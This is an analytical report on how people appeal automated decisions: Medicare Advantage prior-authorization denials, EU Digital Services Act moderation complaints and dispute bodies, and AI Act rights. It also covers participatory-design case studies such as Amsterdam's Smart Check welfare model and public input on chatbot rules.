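Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 2024, 33 million people were enrolled in Medicare Advantage, the version that private insurers run. Before paying for expensive care such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay, these insurers usually require the doctor to ask for approval, and some use AI to review the requests.

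*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, analyses figures that insurers must send to the government. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Only 11.5% of those denials led to an appeal, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

| What happened to the denial | Share of all denials | Approximate number |
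|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 9.3% | 380,000 |
| Appealed and upheld | 2.2% | 90,000 |
| Never appealed | 88.5% | 3.6 million |

Suppose that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. If *u* is the share of wrong denials among those that nobody appealed, then

share of all denials that were wrong = 9.3% + 88.5% × *u*.

The records contain no information about *u*, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If *u* is zero, 9.3% of all denials were wrong, and if it is one, 97.8% were. Insurers therefore wrongly denied between 0.7% and 7.5% of all requests. The share of denials that were wrong would be four in five only if people who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did.

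Changes over time give a weak hint about *u*. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the success rate of appeals stayed above 80%. If only the strongest cases had led to appeals in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have fallen. Many of the people who still don't appeal may therefore have good cases. But the number of members, the insurers' rules and the mix of treatments also changed, and the data are too coarse to separate these effects.

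A high success rate can also mean that few people appeal unless they are sure of winning. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, fewer services need approval. KFF gives separate 2022 figures for three kinds of service. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials known to be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
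| Ambulance journeys | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Some hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |

Denials of ambulance journeys were five times as likely to be reversed as denials of equipment, although equipment decisions would look the least reliable if judged only by how often appeals succeeded.

An overturned denial may still have been correct on the evidence the insurer had, since KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the required paperwork. In that case, the appeal supplied what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. The patient still waited longer for care, but the remedy would be to improve the form rather than the model. Nobody appeals an approval, so we can't tell from appeals whether any of the 48.7 million approved requests were for useless treatment.

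Doctors often file these appeals for their patients, though the figures don't show what share of appeals they file. Doctors have the medical records and learn which arguments work, so their appeals are more informative than most patients' would be. They may also get paid if the treatment goes ahead. The records therefore partly reflect feedback from professionals with their own interests, and may leave out patients whose doctors have no time for paperwork.

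The figures also don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't. A bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using AI. For now, the Medicare records show how appeals work when an organisation makes millions of decisions, but not whether AI makes those decisions better or worse.

### Why the 2025 figures look lower

Since March 2026, insurers in several government programmes have had to publish their own figures. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% for policies sold through the federal insurance marketplace.

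The Medicare Advantage figures of 80.7% for 2024 and 67% for 2025 measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that insurers' denials became more accurate. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and covers only large insurers, which together have 69% of members. It also weights each insurer by its number of members, while the 2024 figure counts every appeal equally.

Weighting can greatly change the overall success rate of appeals. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One hears 900 appeals and grants 90% of them, and the other hears 100 and grants 40%. Counting every appeal equally gives a success rate of 85%, but weighting by membership gives 65%. Real insurers' success rates differ by about this much. In 2025, Centene overturned more than 90% of the denials that people appealed, and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. Only 1.6% of Kaiser's denials were appealed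 in 2024, so weighting by membership gives its few appeals much more influence than counting every appeal equally.

Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can repeat the calculation of known reversals for 2025. An insurer that reports a 0% success rate may have rejected every appeal or received none.

Of the three programmes, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends appeals that insurers reject to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more carefully, which could explain why more of those appeals succeed. A low success rate might therefore mean either that an insurer's first decisions were good or that it reviewed appeals poorly.

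Some bills in Congress would make the overturn rate a target by penalising insurers that overturn too many of their own denials on appeal. An insurer could avoid the penalty by making better initial decisions, but also by granting fewer appeals. Independent review would make the second option harder.

### Removed posts and suspended accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, restrict an account or leave up something they reported, starting with a complaint to the platform. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users challenged this way.

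Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that the platforms reversed 39% of 45 million decisions. The rate varied widely between platforms. The clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 94%, TikTok 46% and YouTube 10%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate".

YouTube's figures show why the reversal rate is a poor measure of error. In the first half of 2025, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube decided about 2.2 million complaints, including those about advertisements, and reversed its original decision in 40% of them. In the second half, it decided 7 million and reversed 10%. YouTube probably didn't become that much more accurate in six months. More likely, the mix of complaints changed or YouTube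 counted them differently. The EU introduced a standard reporting format between the two periods. Also, among complaints about ordinary videos in the first half, most reversals concerned limits on a video's earnings, which Google says it expects to reverse often.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the late-2025 reports of eight large platforms and found problems in all of them. Platforms must also send the Commission a record of each moderation decision for a public database, so the two sources should roughly agree. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported 30 million removals and restrictions that it made on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database contained only 170,000.

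Such gaps make it hard to put even a lower bound on platforms' errors. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025, which is 2.8% of the 259 million such actions in its report, or 4.2% of the 169 million in the database. It also reported that its moderation tools had a precision of 97.6%, meaning that only 2.4% of the content they flagged was acceptable. Successful appeals alone exceed that share, so the precision figure is hard to take at face value. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, though, since complaints can concern human decisions, content left up or actions from an earlier period.

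### Decisions made without seeing the post

A user who disagrees with the platform's answer can go to an independent dispute body for free. There were eleven of these bodies by September 2026. Few people use them. Maynard counts about 15,000 disputes in the second half of 2025, or one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform.

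That figure is less alarming than it seems because not every case was examined. A dispute body may rule for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* lists these default decisions separately for the year to March 2026.

| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
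| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Ruled for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 59% of the cases that the centre reviewed. Counting default decisions as wins raises that to 88%, close to Maynard's figure for all dispute bodies, so defaults probably explain much of his figure too. Another body, User Rights, also decides many cases without seeing the content. Eder and Russo, who work for User Rights, report with their colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it lacked the necessary information in 66% of decisions on restricted content where it expected the platform to supply that information.

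A default decision shows that the platform didn't cooperate, not that it was wrong. The share of the centre's decisions in which platforms were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one. The reviewed cases are a poor guide to the default cases, which mostly concern suspended accounts. The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspensions but received enough information to review fewer than 150, and users won only 35% of those.

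The 59% figure also depends on who brought the cases. Almost half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech, and the centre overturned 70% of those decisions. Users won 48% of the remaining cases. Campaign groups submitted many of the hate-speech disputes in bulk. Reviewers usually agreed with these disputes, so the bulk submission isn't evidence of dishonesty, but it means that the 59% figure isn't an estimate of how often platforms make mistakes.

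Some platforms told the centre that they couldn't find the content, even when the user had supplied the agreed details. Others sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. YouTube said in 2025 that it wasn't sending content because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun to send content.

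### Whether platforms comply

The law requires platforms to engage with dispute bodies in good faith but doesn't make their rulings binding. A platform that withholds content and loses by default can therefore keep the account suspended.

Eder and colleagues report figures from User Rights on how often platforms ended up treating content as the dispute body thought they should. TikTok did so in nearly 90% of cases and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in about 13%. These figures include cases in which the body agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. They also report that users got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

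Other records suggest that many rulings have no effect. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech or support media diversity, and knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies ruled against Google 66 times after considering the merits, and Google carried out none of them.

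Some disputes end before the body rules because the platform reads the user's explanation and changes its decision. These made up 36% of User Rights' completed cases overall, but more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. The user gets the same result as a win, and these reversals suggest that some internal reviews had missed something a second look could correct.

### What the 1.65 million suspensions measure

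Appeals stop being informative if people with bad cases file them as readily as people with good ones, as with the 600 refused loan applicants. A spammer, for example, loses nothing by contesting every deletion. The Digital Services Act therefore lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" ones.

At first sight, this happens on a huge scale. Maynard found that platforms reported 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, including 1,516,915 at YouTube. He interprets these as suspensions of people who filed junk appeals. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms must report how many suspensions they imposed on users for misusing their services, which supports his interpretation.

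Google's earlier report suggests that the 1.5 million may be appeals, many of them from the same advertisers, rather than people. For the first half of 2025, Google stated that YouTube didn't restrict anyone's ability to complain, so it had no user suspensions to report. A separate table showed that Google had suspended or not processed 114,362 appeals about advertisements on YouTube because it considered the appeals manifestly unfounded. If YouTube was counting the same thing in both periods, the number rose thirteenfold in six months.

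The reports show that YouTube refuses to process many appeals, but even a correct count of them wouldn't show how many people try to game the system. The platform decides which appeals are unfounded. Google says that once it has flagged someone, it closes their appeals without assessing them, so some of those appeals could have been valid. A persistent advertiser who is sure the software made a mistake looks much the same in these figures as one trying to wear the reviewers down. Someone independent would have to check a random sample of the rejected appeals to tell the two apart.

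Charging for appeals would discourage hopeless ones, but would also deter people with good cases and little money. The outside dispute bodies instead charge the platforms, regardless of who wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards quantity over quality, and call for research into the effects. A fee refunded to users who win would deter people who expect to lose, but it could also deter people who were wrongly banned, since they can't be sure of winning, especially if the platform withholds the evidence.

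### Whether a reversal changes more than one case

When a platform restores a post, it learns that its software or human reviewer probably made a mistake. It could add the corrected decision to its training data, adjust the threshold at which the software removes a post, or rewrite an unclear rule. Eder and colleagues recommend such steps and point out that better moderation would save platforms money on disputes, but they give no example of a platform that has taken these steps.

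The documented corrections concern single cases. For example, a Romanian TikTok user appealed after losing an account over a post that TikTok had called hateful. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with TikTok and recommended restoring the post and removing the penalty from the account. TikTok told the centre it had done so. In describing the case, the centre does not say whether TikTok changed how it treats similar posts.

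The Medicare Advantage figures also show no clear sign that insurers used successful appeals to stop repeating mistakes. If they had, we might expect fewer denials, or fewer reversals among the denials that people appealed. Insurers denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. The reversal rate stayed above 80% throughout, and by 2024 insurers had been overturning most appealed denials for six years. Insurers may have corrected some rules while introducing new ones, which these totals would hide.

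An operator that does retrain on reversals needs to account for differences in who appeals. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 500 patients in each of two towns. In one town 100 appeal successfully, and in the other only 10 do. A model that learns from the reversals alone would treat denials in the first town as ten times as likely to be wrong. It would then approve more requests there and leave the other town's patients no better off. The insurer could avoid this by having doctors re-examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

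Appeals may be more useful for finding patterns that the operator can investigate. The Slovak organisation digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about hateful posts, nearly all in Slovak, that platforms had left up. Reviewers sided with digiQ in 84% of the disputes where they could see the post. This suggests a weakness in how platforms moderate Slovak, but the figure isn't an error rate because digiQ chose the posts. The centre passed on examples from digiQ and two other groups for an EU report on the risks that large platforms pose. That could lead regulators to demand a change to the system, but the centre reports no such change so far.

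Massachusetts provides the clearest example of records leading to a new rule, though the records weren't of appeals. In 2025 the state required insurers to report detailed figures on approval requests by type of care. KFF reports that it then banned approval requirements for a range of services, including some, such as physiotherapy, for which insurers had received many requests and approved most of them. Regulators had the power to act on the figures, and they learned from the approvals that the checks often achieved little, which appeals couldn't have shown them.

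### Why so few people appeal

Some people accept the decision, find another treatment or post something else. Others would like to challenge it and can't. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes five ways in which a challenge to an automated decision can fail:

1. Opacity: the person isn't told why the decision went against them.
2. Explanation without evidence: they get a reason, but can't check it or produce anything to rebut it.
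3. Evidence without a forum: they could show that the decision was wrong, but have nowhere to take the evidence.
4. A forum without standards: they can appeal, but nobody has said what would count as a good case.
5. Standards without remedies: they win, and nothing changes.

Someone who expects to fail at any of these points has little reason to appeal. For example, a Facebook user who knows how rarely Meta carries out User Rights' decisions might not bother. The default decisions don't fit neatly into the list, because in those cases the user has a forum but the forum can't get the evidence.

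Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about automated decisions from 2012 to 2025. Of the finished cases, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those with none won 1 of 11. In one American case, a regulator could compare the results for many people and show that a company's hiring software rejected older applicants, which an applicant who saw only their own rejection couldn't have done.

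Access to evidence may not explain the whole difference. Lawyers tend to pursue cases they expect to win, and Stewart warns that this selection almost certainly affects the result. He also coded all the cases himself, and the data leave out people who never went to court. The study therefore supports the idea that evidence matters once a dispute has begun, but it can't be used to estimate how many people each barrier keeps from appealing.

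Medicare Advantage suggests that the reasons people don't appeal are often simpler. Its members have a place to appeal, an independent reviewer and a good chance of winning, yet people appeal barely one denial in nine. KFF describes the process as potentially complicated and time-consuming, and many of the people who need it are ill. Some may also not know that they can appeal, or how often appeals succeed.

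Small practical obstacles matter on social media too. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms don't clearly tell users that dispute bodies exist. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made binding Meta's promises to simplify how people report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta has four months to make the changes. This should bring in more reports, both good and bad. If the share of reports that lead Meta to remove something does not fall as the number rises, the extra clicks were mostly keeping out people with a valid concern.

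### Rights under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives people in the EU two further rights. The first, under Article 85, allows anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act to complain to the national authority that enforces it. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a new decision.

The right to an explanation mentioned earlier, in Article 86, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ordinary content moderation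 isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 86 wouldn't normally help someone whose post a platform has removed.

Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. However, the EU has postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

Of the items on Stewart's list, Article 86 addresses opacity. A refused loan applicant could learn that the lender's model gave a lot of weight to a low income figure, but if that figure was wrong, Article 86 wouldn't let them rerun the model with the correct one. Article 85 provides a forum for breaches of the Act but not for mistaken decisions. A lender could follow the Act and still refuse someone who would have repaid. That person would have to contest the refusal through the lender's own appeal process or another law, such as the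 EU's data protection rules, which let people challenge some fully automated decisions.

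## Case studies of affected people taking part in design

By the time people can appeal a system's decision, it is too late for them to question what the system is for. A welfare applicant may be able to contest a decision about her benefits, but not the city's choice to let software pick whom to investigate. Participatory design asks affected people about such choices before the system is finished. It began in Scandinavia as a way to give workers a say over the technology they used. In AI, it now covers anything from commenting on a screen layout to deciding that the system should not be built.

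### A charity's rule for sharing out food

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would recommend recipients and share the food more evenly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives.

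Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved to settle this trade-off. Over a year they worked with three of the charity's employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

Participants first looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. The recipients differed in travel time, size, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and how much they had received lately. The researchers then fitted a separate model to each person's choices. It gives a recipient with features *x* the score *β*·*x*, where *β* holds that person's weights, and assumes that

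P(person chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ((*β*·*x* − *β*·*y*) / *s*).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives 50% when the two scores are equal, and *s* reflects how inconsistent the person's choices are. Suppose poverty and travel time are each measured from 0 to 1, and someone's weights for them are 2 and −1. A pantry at 0.9 for poverty and 0.8 for travel time scores 1.0, while one at 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.5, so this person would usually send the food to the poorer, more distant pantry. The method resembles the training of a chatbot's reward model, except that each person has their own weights.

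Fifteen participants also wrote a rule by hand, giving points for each feature, and then chose whether that rule or their fitted model better matched their beliefs. Ten chose the fitted model. Lee and colleagues tested both on 50 new pairs. Among the 14 people with full results, the fitted models matched their choices 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the handwritten rules.

The two methods sometimes drew different opinions from the same person. One employee emphasised travel time when choosing between pairs, because the choices made her think of daily operations, but her handwritten rule favoured poor areas. She kept the model fitted to her choices. A man from a recipient organisation kept his handwritten rule because he trusted his principles more than his case-by-case answers, even though the rule matched only 76% of his choices and the fitted model matched 90%. An operator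 that uses only one method may therefore mistake an answer that depends on how the question was asked for a firm preference.

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave 46% of the voting weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each employee's model therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each recipient organisation's had three. The dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

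### What the food-donation results compare

To test the algorithm, the researchers replayed 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Result | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = equal shares, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
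| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In hypothetical deliveries, the algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical journey. The researchers made sure that each recipient was open and took that type of food, but nobody had to find a driver or get the recipient to agree.

The replay also compares an algorithm with dispatchers, so it can't show what participation added. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so an even spread requires no special knowledge. The employees put far more weight on travel time and how long a recipient had waited than on anything else, and they held almost half the votes. Their three models alone might have produced shorter drives and a more even spread, though perhaps with less food for poor areas.

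Participants thought the result was fair, and all of them said that the charity's openness and the range of people involved had raised their trust. But they had volunteered for the study and spent hours building the algorithm, and the researchers didn't ask anyone who had been left out. One donor called the result fair partly because he had come to trust the researchers. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw everyone's models and learned how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

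The clearest evidence that taking part produced new information is a small finding about volunteer drivers. Staff had assumed that drivers cared most about short journeys, but the drivers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One employee realised that she had mostly been hearing from people with complaints. The same selection problem affects appeals and reports, and the charity found it by asking people who hadn't complained.

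The people who ate the food took no part in the design. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. These staff know their clients, but their organisations also have interests of their own. For example, a pantry that serves 50 people a month gains from a rule that favours small pantries. Even without understanding how food is dispatched, clients can say whether it arrives in time to cook and whether they can eat it.

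### Parents and caseworkers on child welfare models

Pantry staff probably want much the same for their clients as the clients do, but child protection agencies and the parents they investigate often want different things. Many American agencies use predictive models, mostly to help decide which families to investigate. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven online workshops with 35 people, mainly parents who had been through the system and people who worked in it. Some were both. The researchers worked independently of any agency and asked whether agencies should use these models at all.

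Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, and five agreed. Only one trusted child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, while 26 did not.

Parents and workers both said that agencies punish struggling families instead of supporting them, and feared that models would lead agencies to investigate more families. They expected biased records to produce biased scores. Caseworkers worried about taking the blame if they overruled a high score and something went wrong. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, argued that the models' scores rest on a misreading of the data. Six past cases on a family's file might mean that the agency had failed to help six times, which would make them better evidence about the agency than about the parents.

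Participants had plenty of proposals:

- use the data to evaluate agencies, workers and the people who report families
- advise teachers and others who must report suspected abuse when not to do so, and where else a family could get help
- leave out postcodes and demographic details, and count a family's strengths as well as its risks
- give affected families more control over policy and technology
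- spend the money on families directly, or abolish the system

Some wanted models to direct help to families, but others warned that parents would avoid asking for help if it put them under watch.

Parents whom an agency has investigated have an interest in fewer investigations. They may still be right, but agreement from people with other interests is more informative. Several of the participants who wanted data used to evaluate child protection workers were caseworkers or managers, who would face more scrutiny as a result. Children were the least represented, because the researchers excluded anyone under 18 and recruited few adults who had been fostered or adopted. A child in danger at home may want more scrutiny of the family than the parents do.

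An agency's records can test some of the objections. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model since 2016 to help staff decide which calls about children to investigate. Stanford researchers evaluated it for the county in 2019 and found no rise in the share of children investigated, which is evidence against the fear of wider surveillance, at least there. The evidence on race is less reassuring. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by several of the workshop researchers and others, estimated that if the county had followed the model's scores alone, its investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The county objected that this scenario was hypothetical, since staff can overrule the score. The estimate and the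 objection could both be right, because the estimate is for the model alone and the county was defending how staff use it.

No agency had agreed to act on the workshops. One participant suspected that developers wanted to hear objections early to get better at resisting them. People with no formal role in design have sometimes had more effect. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm for predicting which children would end up in the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

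### Amsterdam consults its welfare recipients

Affected people in Amsterdam had an official channel for feedback. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes a city trying hard to avoid repeating earlier scandals. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after officials, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

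Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. City staff presented it in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, credits the council with valuable input. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it made three objections:

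1. Variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the system.
2. Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate.
3. The city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and continued the project. It later listed Smart Check in a public register of algorithms, which partly answered the third objection. But elected city councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

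Before the pilot, the city tested a first version on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch had been flagged wrongly. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to share the burden of needless investigations equally. Benefit recipients could have made that judgment about what matters as well as any data scientist.

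The city then reweighted the past cases used in training until the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western nationals about equally often. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### What the Smart Check pilot found

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

| Who or what chose the cases | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
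|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before Smart Check | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men (by 14%) and non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) |
| Adjusted model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and the journalists found it no better at identifying cases worth investigating. Openresearch.amsterdam, however, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias test was inconclusive. The pilot's design couldn't settle this disagreement because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' initial check, leaving no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

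Part of the failure may have come from the training data. More than half of the past cases used for training were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such cases will tend to flag too many people unless its operator raises the threshold for flagging. Lighthouse Reports considers that problem easy to fix but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

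In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

The pilot only partly supports the council's warning about discrimination. The council had objected to variables such as age, which Smart Check no longer used by the time of the pilot, and the bias found in the pilot was in the same direction as the caseworkers' bias. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory too. The pilot gave the city good reason not to trust Smart Check, but scrapping it didn't make the process fair to applicants.

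The pilot is more informative about proportionality. The council put fraud at about 3% of applications. If caseworkers flag 7% of 1,600 applications, that is 112 people, of whom about 48 would have done something wrong. Even a perfect model could spare only about 64 people a needless investigation, while processing the personal data of all 1,600. It might also catch cases that caseworkers missed, and the city was looking for honest errors as well as fraud, so 64 is only a rough guide to the benefit. No pilot can settle whether that benefit would justify the intrusion, so the council's rights-based objection would have stood even if Smart Check had worked.

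### Separating the council's knowledge from its interests

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved Smart Check. If he was right, the city could not learn from the council's refusal whether this particular model was any good, just as a lender learns nothing from an appeal if every refused applicant files one. The council's reasons could still be informative, because anyone can check whether a model uses year of birth, or how many applications turn out to be fraudulent, regardless of what the person who raised the point stands to gain.

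The recipients seem to have refused because they doubted the city's promise of fewer investigations, after decades of dealing with the same department. A wish for less scrutiny doesn't explain the refusal very well, because recipients who believed the promise had a selfish reason to say yes. The journalists' account of the pilot suggests that those who doubted the promise were right.

Support from outside the council helps, though none of the advisers was completely neutral. Hans de Zwart, a former head of a digital rights group who advised the city, also told it to stop. He had no benefits at stake, but he already held strong views on surveillance. Deloitte, which the city was paying, gave its approval. The city could have run a better test by asking the council and the project team, before the pilot, to write down what they expected, including how many people the model would flag and which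 groups it would treat worst. It could then have seen whose predictions came closer.

Amsterdam no longer has this council. The city government repealed the council's founding rules (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) on a proposal dated 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the alderman stopped Smart Check. The timing alone isn't evidence of a link. The rules for a new advisory council bar former members of the old one from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). This may be an ordinary term limit, but it excludes the people who know most about how the city handled the old council's advice.

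The public record of Smart Check does not reflect the result. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists among its advantages that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

### Asking the public about a chatbot's rules

A chatbot affects too many kinds of people for a council of 15 to represent them all, so developers have turned to samples of the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the popular statements into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own set. They then trained one model on each set.

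This project did compare two models. They scored about the same on knowledge and mathematics, and people who tried them found them equally helpful and harmless, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. The difference might come from what the public wanted or from how the researchers worded it, since the two sets of principles differed in both. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to its own principles for the Claude 3 models.

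OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and compared their views with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. A change to the document passes the action test only if the models then behave differently, which has to be measured separately.

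Most people in a representative sample of 1,000 are not among those a given rule affects most. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were receiving welfare at the end of 2024, in a city of more than 900,000. A representative sample of 1,000 residents would include fewer than 40 of them. If all of them opposed Smart Check and everyone else supported it, the survey would show 96% support. A general sample works better for rules that affect everyone in similar ways, such as how a chatbot should discuss elections. It is also harder to game than an open consultation, because a campaign can't choose who gets invited.

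Another substitute is to ask people who handle affected people's problems. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied software that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Their eight participants were city staff, members of civil society groups and ombudsmen, who mediate between residents and the city. They identified dangers that the city's algorithm register alone would not have revealed, including residents being unable to contest a wrongful decision. Ombudsmen see many cases and understand the procedures, but they mostly meet residents who have already complained, so they may miss the same people the food charity overlooked.

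### What participants are allowed to change

Smart Check is unusual because affected people could tell the operator to stop, even though the operator didn't have to comply. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods.

| Feature of the project | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants influenced the user interface | 80 |
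| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its features, aims or thresholds | 8 |
| The project sought participants' help in shaping the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

Most project teams could therefore learn how to present a system, but had little chance of finding out that its goal was wrong. The last row shows zero partly because the review included only projects that designed an AI system, and a project that participants stopped early might never have led to a paper.

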